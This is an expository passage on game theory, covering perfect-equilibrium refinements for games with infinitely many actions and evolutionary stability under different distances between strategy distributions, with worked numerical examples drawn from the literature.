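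Neither requirement carries over to a continuum of actions. A strategy can give positive probability to only countably many actions, because at most 10 actions can have probability 1/10 or more, at most 100 can have 1/100 or more, and so on. The usual replacement is a *completely mixed* strategy, which gives positive probability to every nonempty open set of actions, as the uniform strategy does.

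The best-reply requirement fails in the grain market, where both merchants charge 10 in equilibrium. Any mistake by the rival lowers the rival's average price below 10, and the best reply is then also below 10, however rare the mistakes are. The best replies approach 10 as the mistakes get rarer.

### Strong and weak perfect equilibrium

In *Equilibrium Refinement for Infinite Normal-Form Games*, Simon and Stinchcombe (1995) therefore require only that players come close to a best reply, in one of two senses. Let σ be a completely mixed profile.

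- σ is *strongly ε-perfect* if each player's strategy is within ε, in total variation, of some best reply to σ. The player then chooses an optimal action except with probability below ε.
- σ is *weakly ε-perfect* if each player's strategy is within ε of some best reply in the Prokhorov metric. The player then comes within ε of an optimal action except with probability below ε.

A strongly or weakly perfect equilibrium is a weak limit of such profiles as ε goes to zero. In the grain market, suppose each merchant charges b 99% of the time and a uniformly random price otherwise. The average price is 0.99b + 0.05, and b is a best reply to it if b = (10.05 + 0.99b)/2, or about 9.95. This profile is strongly ε-perfect for every ε above 0.01. As mistakes get rarer, b approaches 10, so both charging 10 is strongly perfect. Weak convergence is needed here because the pure strategies 9.95 and 10 are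 at total variation distance 1.

Every strongly perfect equilibrium is weakly perfect, but the converse is false. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (Flesch, Kops and colleagues, 2025) analyses a counterexample from Simon and Stinchcombe. Ben chooses y from 0 to 1 and receives −y, so his best choice is 0. Ann can stay out and receive y/8, or choose x from 0 to 1. If she chooses x, she receives x when x is below y/2, and y − x otherwise. It is an equilibrium for both to choose 0, and Ann is then indifferent between choosing 0 and staying out.

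If Ben chooses 0 with probability 99% and a uniformly random number otherwise, staying out earns Ann 0.000625 on average. Choosing 0 earns her nothing, and any positive x gives her a negative average payoff, because she loses x with probability 99% and gains at most x otherwise. The same argument works for all rare mistakes, so Ann stays out, and the equilibrium in which both choose 0 is not strongly perfect.

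It is weakly perfect, because under this definition Ben may miss his target slightly every time. If he nearly always chooses 0.01, Ann earns about 0.005 by choosing 0.005 and only about 0.00125 by staying out. Her best reply is close to 0, as required.

*Perfect and limit admissible perfect equilibria in discontinuous games* (Carbonell-Nicolau, 2011) compares what the definitions guarantee. In compact games with continuous payoffs, strongly and weakly perfect equilibria always exist, and in finite games both agree with Selten's. Strongly perfect equilibria are also limits of exact equilibria in perturbed games, where the rules force each player to make some mistakes but otherwise leave them free to optimise. Carbonell-Nicolau proves that this property is equivalent to strong perfection, even if payoffs are discontinuous. Weakly perfect equilibria can lack it. For example, Ben would never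 aim at 0.01 if he could aim at 0. Simon and Stinchcombe prefer the strong approach.

### An equilibrium that only dominated strategies can reach

A strategy is weakly dominated if another does at least as well against everything the opponents might play and better against something. In a finite game, no player uses a weakly dominated strategy in a perfect equilibrium. Simon and Stinchcombe found that no such guarantee is possible for infinite games, because some have only one equilibrium, and it includes weakly dominated strategies.

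One game of this kind uses payoffs from Carbonell-Nicolau (2011), *On Equilibrium Refinement for Discontinuous Games*. Two players choose numbers from 0 to ½. A player who chooses x against y receives x if x is at most y/2, and y(1 − x)/(2 − y) otherwise. Against any positive y, the payoff rises until x reaches y/2 and then falls, so each player wants to choose half of the other's number. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to choose 0. Mixed strategies add no other equilibria, because no best reply exceeds half of the largest number the opponent might choose, and this can hold for both players only if both always choose 0.

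Yet every other action weakly dominates the action 0. All actions earn 0 against 0, but every positive x earns a positive payoff against any positive y, where the action 0 still earns 0.

Simon and Stinchcombe therefore require only *limit admissibility*, under which players give probability zero to the interior of the set of weakly dominated actions. Playing 0 is limit admissible here, because every positive x up to ¼ is the unique best reply to 2x and so is undominated. Both strongly and weakly perfect equilibria are limit admissible in continuous games.

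### A Wasserstein distance gives the same weak limits

Weak perfection uses the Prokhorov metric ρ, but using W_1 instead would give the same equilibria. Gibbs and Su's bounds, ρ² ≤ W_1 ≤ (D + 1)ρ, also apply to the distance from a strategy to the nearest best reply, so if that distance goes to zero under one metric along a sequence of profiles, it also does under the other.

Using W_1 in the weak definition changes only the values of ε. For prices from 0 to 10, a weakly 0.01-perfect profile is within 0.11 of best replies in W_1, and a profile within 0.01 of best replies in W_1 is weakly ε-perfect for every ε above 0.1. The exponent s does not matter either, because every W_s has the same convergent sequences. Replacing total variation with W_1 in the strong definition, however, would turn strong perfection into weak perfection.

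### What goes wrong with finite grids

Simon and Stinchcombe's third approach applies Selten's idea to finite sets of actions that fill up the action sets, and takes limits. Bajoori, Flesch and Vermeulen (2011), in *Perfect equilibrium in games with compact action spaces*, criticise it with several examples. In one, both players choose numbers from 0 to 1, the first player always receives 0, and the second player's payoff is

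- (y − 1)x if x ≤ y,
- (y + 1)x − 2y if x ≥ y.

Choosing y = 0 gives the second player a payoff of x, the most this player can get whatever x is. But suppose the second player's grid is 1/n, 2/n, …, 1, without 0, and the first player means to choose 0 but mostly chooses 1/n by mistake. Then every grid action below 1 gives the second player a negative payoff, while y = 1 gives 0. So the second player chooses 1 on every grid, and also in the limit equilibrium, where 1 is as far as possible from the dominant action 0.

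A fine grid usually lowers a player's payoff only slightly. Here, playing 1/n, the grid point next to 0, gives only about 2/n less than playing 0 against x = 1/n. This loss vanishes as the grid gets finer, but the payoff differences that the first player's mistakes create vanish at the same rate.

Bajoori and colleagues fix this by comparing players' strategies with best replies in the whole game. A player with a dominant strategy then always uses one. But they also find an equilibrium that passes this stricter test in which both players use an action that is not limit admissible.

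The grid approach can also exclude too much. Bajoori and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which both players give every open set positive probability, so it is strongly perfect without added mistakes. No sequence of grids leads to it, because each player's largest number would have to be smaller than the other's. The same contradiction arises in Dilmé's game with the sequence 1, ½, ¼ and so on.

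### The metric decides which duplicate is perfect

Bajoori and colleagues also show that the topology of the action set can separate two actions with identical payoffs. Ann receives 0 if she chooses top and 1 if she chooses bottom, so she always prefers bottom. Ben chooses a whole number k or ∞, where the whole numbers converge to ∞. The actions 1 and ∞ both give him 0 whatever Ann does. Any other k gives him 1/k if Ann chooses top and −1/k² if she chooses bottom.

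If Ann chooses top by mistake with probability 0.01, Ben's best reply is 198, and it grows without limit as her mistakes get rarer. These replies converge to ∞, so Ben choosing ∞ is perfect. He would earn the same by choosing 1, but that choice is not perfect.

The intrinsic metric, which compares actions by their effect on payoffs, removes the anomaly. Under it, 1 and ∞ are at distance 0 from each other and k is at distance 1/k from both, so the best replies converge to both.

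### A definition that covers every set of actions

A completely mixed strategy can still miss something important. Suppose two players each choose a number from 0 to 1 and receive 1 if both choose exactly 1, and 0 otherwise. If both play the uniform strategy, neither can gain alone. The profile would count as strongly perfect, because the uniform strategy already reaches every open set. It gives the number 1 probability zero, however, so neither player ever learns to value it. (Simon and Stinchcombe meant their definition for continuous payoffs, and this game is outside their scope.)

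Flesch and colleagues define the *carrier* of a strategy as the collection of all sets to which it gives positive probability. No strategy on an interval has the largest possible carrier, since it would have to give every single point positive probability. They therefore consider one carrier at a time. A Nash equilibrium σ is perfect if, for every profile ν and every neighbourhood of σ, the neighbourhood contains

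1. a profile τ that gives positive probability to every set that ν does, and
2. a best reply to τ.

In the example, choosing ν to play 1 with positive probability leaves both players choosing 1 as the only perfect equilibrium.

In finite games this definition agrees with Selten's. In compact games with continuous payoffs, perfect equilibria exist and are all weakly perfect. Flesch and colleagues prove the converse for two-player games in which one player has only two actions, and leave the general case open. In Simon and Stinchcombe's game, the equilibrium where Ann and Ben both choose 0 is perfect in the new sense but not strongly perfect.

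### Mutants and shifts in a population

In evolutionary game theory, a strategy describes a population. Each member plays one action, and the measure μ gives the share of members whose actions lie in each set. Members meet at random, and actions that earn more than the average become more common.

A population P is *evolutionarily stable* if, for every other population Q, there is a positive barrier such that P earns more than Q against the mixture (1 − η)P + ηQ whenever the mutants' share η is below the barrier. P is *uninvadable* if one barrier works for every Q.

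Suppose members choose x from −1 to 1, and a member who meets someone with action y receives −x² + 3xy. Everyone starts at 0. If a share η of mutants with average action m appears, a random opponent's average action is ηm. Members at 0 earn 0. The mutants earn, on average, at most

−m² + 3ηm²,

and less if their actions vary. This is negative or zero for every η below ⅓, and it is negative unless m = 0, in which case the variation in their actions makes the mutants' payoff negative. So 0 is uninvadable, with a barrier of ⅓.

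Against the mixture, the action 0 does better than the mutants' strategy, but the best reply is 1.5ηm. If 10% of members are mutants playing 1, they earn −0.7, members playing 0 earn 0, and a newcomer playing 0.15 would earn 0.0225.

Now suppose the whole population shifts slightly, from 0 to y = 0.1. The best reply to y is 1.5y, which is further from 0. Members at 0.1 earn 0.02, a newcomer at 0.15 earns 0.0225 and a newcomer at 0 earns nothing. If everyone keeps moving to the best reply, the population goes from 0.1 to 0.15, 0.225, 0.34, 0.51 and 0.76, and then to 1, where it stays.

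If 10% of the population mutates from 0 to 1, or if everyone shifts from 0 to 0.1, the new population is at W_1 distance 0.1 from the original. In total variation, the population with mutants is at distance 0.1 and the shifted population is at distance 1. The action 0 is therefore stable against populations close to the original in total variation, but not against all populations close to it in W_1.

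### How strong the interaction may be

Replacing the 3 by a positive number a shows where the different notions of stability part. A population with average m and variance v earns (a − 1)m² − v against itself, and 0 earns nothing against it. For a small positive y:

| payoff −x² + axy | a < 1 | 1 < a < 2 | a > 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| does 0 beat rare mutants? | yes | yes | yes |
| best reply if everyone is at y | closer to 0 | closer to 0 | further from 0 |
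| does 0 beat y if everyone is at y? | yes | no | no |

The middle row corresponds to *continuous stability*, which Eshel and Motro introduced in 1981. If everyone plays an action slightly to one side of a continuously stable action, members who move slightly closer to it do better than members who move slightly further away. The last row corresponds to a stronger condition that Apaloo studied in 1997, under which the action can invade any population where everyone plays the same nearby action.

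Suppose a = 1.5, 99% of members use 0.1, and the other 1% use 0. Members at 0.1 earn about 0.005 and members at 0 earn nothing, so the population ends up at 0.1 and never returns to 0. The best reply is closer to 0, but nobody uses it. If every action in between has some members using it, the population does return to 0.

### Stability when successful actions spread

The standard model of spreading is the *replicator dynamics*, in which the share of each action grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Oechssler and Riedel (1998), in *Evolutionary Dynamics on Infinite Strategy Spaces*, prove that these dynamics are well defined for infinitely many actions if payoffs are bounded. They measure how close two populations are with the variational norm, which is twice the total variation distance.

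Their main stability theorem concerns populations in which everyone plays the same action x. If such a population is uninvadable, then after any change that is small enough in the variational norm, the share playing x only grows. If payoffs are also continuous, the population converges weakly back to x. The theorem applies to the action 0 in the game with a = 3.

It does not apply after a common shift. Suppose the population starts uniformly spread between 0 and 0.2. At time t the density of action x is proportional to exp(t(3m̄x − x²)), where m̄ is the population's mean action averaged from time 0 to t. The density peaks at 1.5m̄, or at 0.2 if 1.5m̄ is larger, so the population gathers at 0.2. If a few members are also spread over all the other actions, the population continues to 1.

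An equilibrium action can be the unique best reply to itself and still be unstable, even in the variational norm. Oechssler and Riedel give a game in which an action x near 1 earns 1 − |x − 1| against 1. Against any other action, 1 earns 0 and every other action earns 1. If 1% of a population playing 1 switches to 1.005, the switchers earn 0.005 less than the rest against 1 but 1 more against 1.005, so they spread.

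van Veelen and Spreij (2009), in *Evolution in games with a continuous action space*, discuss a continuous example, the payoff −x⁴ + 4xy. Everyone at 0 is evolutionarily stable, but the barrier against mutants at x is x²/4. Mutants at 1 need a share of 25%, while mutants at 0.1 need only 0.25%. Van Veelen and Spreij prove that this is the only way barriers can vanish on a compact set with continuous payoffs: if the barriers of a sequence of mutant populations go to zero, the mutants converge weakly to the original population. The mutants to worry about are therefore close in W_1.

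In *On the Dynamic Foundation of Evolutionary Stability in Continuous Models* (2002), Oechssler and Riedel used the weak topology, in which shifting the whole population slightly counts as a small change. They showed that none of evolutionary stability, uninvadability, continuous stability and Apaloo's condition guarantees stability in this topology. They proposed *evolutionary robustness*, which requires a population to earn more against every weakly close population than that population earns against itself. For the payoff −x² + axy, this holds at 0 exactly when a < 1. It fails at a = 1, one of their examples, because a newcomer at 0 earns the same against a population at y as that population earns against itself.

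Robustness guarantees stability under the replicator dynamics if two members who meet always receive the same payoff as each other. Subtracting y² from the payoff −x² + axy gives the game this property without changing how actions compare, so 0 is stable for a < 1.

Even a robust population cannot recover from every small shift. If all members move from 0 to exactly y, nobody is left at 0, and the replicator dynamics never bring back an action that nobody uses. Van Veelen and Spreij conclude that on an interval no population returns from every weakly close starting point. *Evolutionary and dynamic stability in continuous population games* avoids this problem by considering only populations whose support includes the original action and whose members all stay within ε of it. The ε condition is the limit of W_s closeness as s grows, and the support condition is an added requirement. For these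 populations, the exact condition for stability is slightly stronger than continuous stability.

### Matching the distance to the question

Under weak closeness, more mistakes and population changes count as small. This makes it easier for an equilibrium to be perfect, because it needs only *some* sequence of small mistakes that supports it. It also makes it harder for a population to be evolutionarily stable, because the population must survive *all* small changes.

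Oechssler and Riedel originally defended the variational norm by arguing that one uniform population can turn into another only if everyone mutates, which is very unlikely. This argument is persuasive if mutations are rare, independent and of any size. It is less persuasive for prices, since a new tax can shift every seller's price slightly at the same time. Van Veelen and Spreij suggest choosing the distance based on which shocks are likely.

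Total variation therefore suits accidents and rare mutants, and W_1 suits imprecise execution and shocks that everyone shares. When a population is spread over infinitely many actions, a small shock in either distance can permanently wipe out a narrow range of actions, so the population may not return to its original state under the replicator dynamics. Van Veelen and Spreij use the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the original population from the shocked one, which is infinite after such a loss.
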